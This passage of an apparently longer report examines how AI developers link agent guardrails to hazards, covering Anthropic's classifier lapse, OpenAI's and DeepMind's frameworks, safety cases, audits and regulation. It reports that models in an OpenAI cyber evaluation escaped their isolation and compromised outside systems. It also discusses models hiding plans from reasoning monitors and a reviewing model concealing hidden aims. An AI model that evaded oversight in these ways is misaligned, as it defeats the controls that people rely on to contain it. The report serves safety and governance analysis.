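The surveys cannot cover companies' internal records. The 157 projects include coding agents from OpenAI and Google, whose code is public but whose hazard analyses, if any, may not be. A guardrail that looks unexplained on GitHub could be fully documented in a private database, and a closed-source agent could have no hazard records.

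### Counting orphaned controls

None of these surveys counts orphaned controls. The nearest figure is Chakrabarti's 0.9% of written instructions with a recorded reason, but many of those instructions concern style, and the guardrails in code may have better records. Researchers could make a direct count like this:

1. Choose 30 agent projects at random, including some with few stars.
2. List every control in each project. Xiong and colleagues' program can find the decisions that depend on the model's output, and a person can then pick out the guards. Permission settings, sandboxes and prompt rules need a separate search.
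3. Pick ten controls per project at random.
4. Have two reviewers independently search the comments, change history, bug reports and documentation for the reason, with a limit of 20 minutes per control.
5. Record whether the reason names a specific hazard, threat or requirement, gives only a general aim such as "security", or is missing.
6. Ask the maintainers about every control without a specific reason.

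The last step distinguishes guardrails whose reasons are known but unrecorded from those whose reasons nobody knows. If a maintainer can explain a guardrail at once, the project can add the reason to its record in a minute, but if nobody can explain it, the project needs to investigate. Maintainers could also point to private records, so that companies' guardrails are not counted as orphans merely because their records are not public.

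Two reviewers would need about 200 hours in total to review the 300 controls. If 40% turned out to be orphans and the controls were unrelated, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. But controls in the same project probably resemble each other, since one team wrote or neglected the records for all of them. With a correlation of 0.2 within projects, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 1.7, to about 9 points, which is still precise enough to tell whether orphans are rare or normal among an agent's guardrails.

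The researchers could also get the missing figure for untested controls from the same sample by running the switch-off test on all 300. They could then compare controls with and without a recorded reason. If the controls with reasons also have better tests, that would be some evidence that traceability helps, although careful teams may both record reasons and write better tests.

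## What AI companies publish and regulators ask for

A search of public repositories misses whatever the largest AI companies record in private, but they publish some of their reasoning elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a published safety framework that sets out the dangers the company watches for and how it plans to respond. They also issue system cards, which describe the tests of a particular model. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published risk reports, in which it estimates the danger that remains after its safeguards. A reader can follow much of the chain from threat to test for biological weapons, but much less of it for a guardrail that stops an agent from deleting files.

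### A biological threat at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's framework for catastrophic risks, and a page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December lists it as the current version. Its central table matches dangerous capabilities with safeguards. One row concerns a model that could significantly help somebody with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The chain for this threat is:

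| Step | Public record |
|---|---|
| Threat | Somebody with basic training uses the model to make and release a known weapon |
| Safeguard | Classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who is exempt from them, and a watch for new ways around them |
| Test | Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for getting past the classifiers, and an automated attacker |
| Result | The automated attacker did at least as well as all the bounty hunters together |
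| Residual risk | Low for the models of February 2026, which Anthropic had first rated very low |

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) compares the automated attacker with bounties that ran from April to September. The result measures the attacker's strength. A stronger attacker makes a better test of the classifiers, but judging their strength requires knowing how many of its attacks got through.

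The record also includes the safeguard's drawbacks, so anyone who wants to relax it knows both what it guards against and whom it inconveniences. When Anthropic published *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, its general-use model Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this prevented professional biologists from using Fable 5 for their research, and explained that the rule existed because the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

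### Eleven months without filters

This chain broke at a point the table doesn't show. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could see what the classifiers would have stopped. Anthropic published its first risk report during this period, in February 2026, without considering these platforms.

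The threat, classifier and test were correctly linked, but one route to the model had no classifier. Dai and colleagues found that nearly all open-source agents have several routes where this could happen. A simple weekly test would have exposed the gap. It would send through every route a harmless request that the classifiers always block, and raise an alarm if the model answered or the log stayed empty.

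After discovering the problem, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 reliably recognises dangerous conversations, which Anthropic could estimate by checking what share of all known attack-exercise conversations it had flagged. Anthropic concluded that it probably has more gaps of this kind than it had thought.

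### Moving the threshold

A company can also remove a threat from its published criteria when the threat is no less dangerous than before. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding might have called for stronger safeguards. The new wording may be better, but readers should treat the change like deleting a hazard from the refund agent's list, which improves the coverage figure without changing the agent.

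The tests for the new threshold are also open to question. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a model for vetted users, puts the model below the threshold "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), criticises Anthropic for developing no new automated tests for this threshold since at least 28 May. In one test, on designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and one million tokens (pieces of text). The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so a low score for the model could partly reflect its more limited resources.

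The two columns of safeguards in Anthropic's table are worth copying. One lists what the company plans to do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, but it recommends that the industry build models that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal or trick. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone, because it argues that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace. The difference between the columns is a public record of risk that the company's plan may not cover. Anthropic can still do more than it has promised. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up.

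### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's clearest link between safeguards and a specific threat concerns cyberattacks. Its *Path to Astra* describes the threat as a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached this level, which its framework labels Critical and which requires stronger safeguards.

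OpenAI had already begun to add guardrails. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, covers more secure research environments and wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they act. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Because of that overhead, someone will eventually propose switching the monitoring off, and will need to know exactly which threat it addresses.

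OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised outside systems. The incident was an unplanned but informative test of those controls. However, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the evaluation provided little evidence about the safeguards customers would face, which need separate tests.

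OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also makes tracing harder because it groups safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A reader looking for safeguards against the cyber threat has to search all three stages and work out which safeguards apply.

Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels. One is reached when a model could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, as quoted in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Under the September 2025 version of the framework, a governance body must approve a safety case for a model that reaches such a level before the model is released. The framework sets the order of these steps but leaves the choice of safeguards to the safety case.

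| Company | Threat | Safeguard | Test | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with a known biological weapon | Classifiers and access controls | Bounties and an automated attacker | One route to the model had no classifiers |
| OpenAI | Attacks on well-protected computer systems | Isolation, monitoring and protection against misuse | Evaluations of cyber ability | Reduced safeguards during the test |
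| Google DeepMind | Help for a non-expert with known biological threats | Chosen in the safety case | Checks on how robust the safeguards are | The framework does not oblige Google to publish the safety case |

### Everyday guardrails

Anthropic's policy covers dangers such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Its table has no row for an agent that deletes a user's files or pays the wrong customer. According to the policy, other documents, such as the rules for users, deal with lesser harms.

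Some ordinary agent guardrails do appear in these documents, but for a different reason. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers the sandboxes, reviews of code changes and action-blocking classifiers that apply when Anthropic's own staff use its agents. It links them to the danger that a model sabotages research or escapes. The same sandbox may also stop an agent from wiping a colleague's files. The report doesn't give that reason, so an engineer who decided that sabotage was no longer a concern could miss it when deciding whether to keep the sandbox.

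System cards cover everyday attacks on agents separately. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 includes the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection (planted instructions). This result helps someone choose a model, but the refund agent's owner can't use it to decide whether the injection classifier G4 is still necessary, because the benchmark did not include G4 or the shop's hazards.

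AI companies have a fair reason for not tracing every guardrail to a hazard, since hazards depend on what the customer does with the agent. That reason doesn't apply to guardrails that a company ships with its own product. For each permission rule in Claude Code, Anthropic could publish the accident or attack it addresses, the versions it was tested on and the known ways around it. Customers could then link those entries to their own hazards.

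### Links inside an argument

A safety case connects the same items as a trace table, but it also gives the reasons why one item supports another. For the refund agent, part of a safety case might be:

- *Claim:* no refund goes to the wrong account.
- *Argument:* money can leave only through the refund tool, and the account check G1 runs on every call to that tool.
- *Evidence:* test T1 passes with G1 on and fails with it off, and the list of the agent's tools contains no other way to pay.
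- *Assumption:* nobody gives the agent another way to pay.

In the trace table, this would be a row with H1, G1 and T1. If the shop later adds a store-credit tool, the row stays the same and T1 still passes, but the assumption becomes false. Anyone who reads the argument can see that the claim is no longer supported.

Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for goals, strategies and evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published template for advanced AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument in between. A reader therefore can't tell why those tests would have caught the attacks that matter.

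Anthropic's August report contains a much larger argument of this type. It concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model works towards something its makers would reject. The report distinguishes three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The remaining risk is then

*R* = Σ *pᵢ* × *hᵢ* × *uᵢ*,

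where *pᵢ* is the probability that kind *i* exists, *hᵢ* is the expected harm if it does, and *uᵢ* is the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. Suppose the probability of one kind is 2% and the safeguards stop 90% of the harm. The remaining risk is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2% of the full harm. If the monitoring turns out to stop only half, the figure rises to 1%. The formula shows exactly where a guardrail enters the argument, although thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts it as arithmetic and doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

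The first of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as carrying out a plan without mentioning it in their written reasoning. As thezvi notes, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. A trace table would not show that dependence. Three monitors could each have a row and a passing test, even if all three relied on the model's inability to hide its reasoning. In a safety case, a single finding against the first claim would require reassessing all three monitors.

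### Joining the model to its surroundings

Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, propose a way to connect arguments about a model with arguments about its use. Their BIG argument (for balanced, integrated and grounded) has four parts:

| Part | Question for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Is it fair to make some customers wait for a person's approval? |
| System safety | Can the whole shop system, including staff, send money to the wrong person? |
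| Purpose-specific model | Does the injection classifier recognise the attacks it was trained on? |
| General-purpose model | Could the underlying language model hide what it is doing? |

The company frameworks mostly address the last part. The everyday guardrails belong mainly to system safety, and only somebody who knows the shop can argue that part. Habli and colleagues want traceable links between the parts, because a claim in one can depend on a claim in another. In their medical example, a learning system recommends treatment for sepsis. One clinical claim is that the system won't needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. That claim depends on a technical claim that training penalised this mistake.

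Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for advanced AI start too late, because developers test a finished model, find no problem and argue that it is safe to release. In aviation, the safety case includes the design decisions that made a failure less likely, and engineers keep it up to date until the aircraft leaves service. For an agent, this would mean recording why the developers gave it a refund tool and which checks must pass before it can use the tool.

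They also want a named person to accept the remaining risk and any side effects of the controls. In their example, a developer uses human feedback to train a model to refuse to help with weapons, then adds another safeguard because the training is imperfect. The training may also make the model more likely to flatter users. Someone has to decide whether to accept this side effect, and the record should include that decision.

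### Confirmation bias and outside challenge

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson raised this objection to safety cases in 2011, and the usual example is the Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety".

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about earlier work at Anthropic, suggests how the bias could arise without bad faith. The team listed nine pathways to disaster and asked what relevant evidence it already had. It made a few dozen small claims from this evidence, then wrote a couple of pages per pathway arguing from the evidence that the risk was low. A team that works in this order may never look for evidence it doesn't already have. It is safer to first write down what evidence would show that a pathway is dangerous, then look for it.

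Another remedy is a risk case, in which somebody argues that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, pointing out that its inventors meant it to replace the safety case and that the UK defence ministry considered and rejected it. These are reasons not to rely on a risk case alone, but they hardly count against having one engineer spend just a day writing the best case against the refund agent.

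Reviewers from outside the company have less reason to defend its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined what Anthropic's February report said about AI that automates AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no fault with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but noted that the argument omitted the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Because the report didn't include this hazard, checking the report's links would not have revealed it. METR wrote this version of the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, which suggests that the challenge had some effect.

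METR had access to a private version of the August report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer who could only accept or reject the report could not have expressed both judgments. The scope of such reviews also matters, since someone reviewing only the section on automated research has no reason to ask whether the biological filters run on a contractor platform.

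Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed the criticisms were fair and published the report anyway. A model can check a long document against thousands of messages faster than any person, but it is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer because a model with hidden aims could also conceal them in its review. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of these reports, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for this one.

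There is limited evidence that safety cases work, even when they are well challenged. British nuclear regulators adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire, and many industries followed. But Habli and colleagues acknowledge that companies and regulators use it because it seems sensible, and that no one has conclusively shown that it works.

### What the law requires

Most of the current rules oblige a company to describe its approach. Few oblige it to connect each control to a risk.

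| Rule | What the company must publish or file | Links between controls and risks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation for the authorities | Measures against identified risks, and a judgement on what remains of each hazard |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | A framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office | For each systemic risk |
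| California's SB 53 | A public framework and reports on new models | A general account of how safeguards follow from risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public framework, from January 2027 | No link for each control |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits every year, from 2028 | Depends on what the auditors examine |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |

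Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a trace table. The provider of a high-risk system must identify known and foreseeable risks, adopt targeted measures against them and test the system against metrics defined in advance. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, which is hard to do without knowing which controls address each hazard. But the article doesn't require providers to trace each control back to a hazard, so a company could comply and still have many controls that aren't linked to any hazard.

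The article also doesn't apply to most of the agents discussed here, because "high-risk" covers uses such as screening job applicants and assessing credit, and a coding agent or a refund agent would usually fall outside it. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases to December 2027.

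Companies with the most capable general-purpose models have had separate EU duties since August 2025. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice describes one way to do so. A company that signs the code must explain to the AI Office why each model's remaining risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Agent developers could also list such conditions to record assumptions such as the $50 refund limit.

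SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large developers of the most powerful models. They must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards based on those assessments, and review whether the safeguards are adequate. A company could meet this requirement by describing a general procedure clearly, without listing individual controls. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so a deleted company database would not normally count.

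The newer state laws add deadlines and outside audits. The RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as the first that any US state requires of such companies. An auditor can do little with a promise of "appropriate safeguards" but could test a framework that names a control for each threat. The audits may therefore push companies to link threats and controls more specifically, or give them a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

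The White House accord could settle more of the detail. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could be modelled on financial auditing. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of large US companies check whether a control is designed to prevent a particular error in the accounts and, separately, whether it operated as designed. Anthropic's biological classifiers might have passed the first check, but they would have failed the second on the contractor platforms if the auditor had known those platforms existed.

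### What to publish and what to show auditors

A public map of controls would help attackers as well as auditors. Yang warned that anyone who knows the rules can word a harmful command to get past them. If Anthropic had published an accurate map in March 2026, it would have shown a route through contractors to models that lacked biological filters. Anthropic believes an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the companies that supplied those contractors.

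Keeping everything private also makes a company's safety claims hard for outsiders to check. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report. After three incidents with Anthropic's models, the company assured US congressman Greg Casar that the safeguards in its released products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar (2026) replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim while the company withheld the logs.

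Giving only auditors access to the details is a sensible compromise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes such an arrangement with four outside organisations, including a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, a procedure for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on when the assessors may publish. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR was allowed to reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text. Without that condition, readers couldn't distinguish a harmless redaction from one that removes the main evidence.

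Companies can also publish more about a gap once they have fixed it. Anthropic described the missing filters in August, four months after fixing them, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same problem. In its review, Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5, criticized the company for completely redacting an informative incident when it could have published an abstract version.

A company could publish the list of hazards for its agent, the general type of control for each, and the number of controls that have no stated reason or no working test. It would give the exact rules, catch rates and unprotected routes only to auditors, who should choose which controls to switch off. With that access, an auditor could also answer Casar by replaying the three incidents with the released safeguards on and publishing only whether the safeguards stopped the agent.
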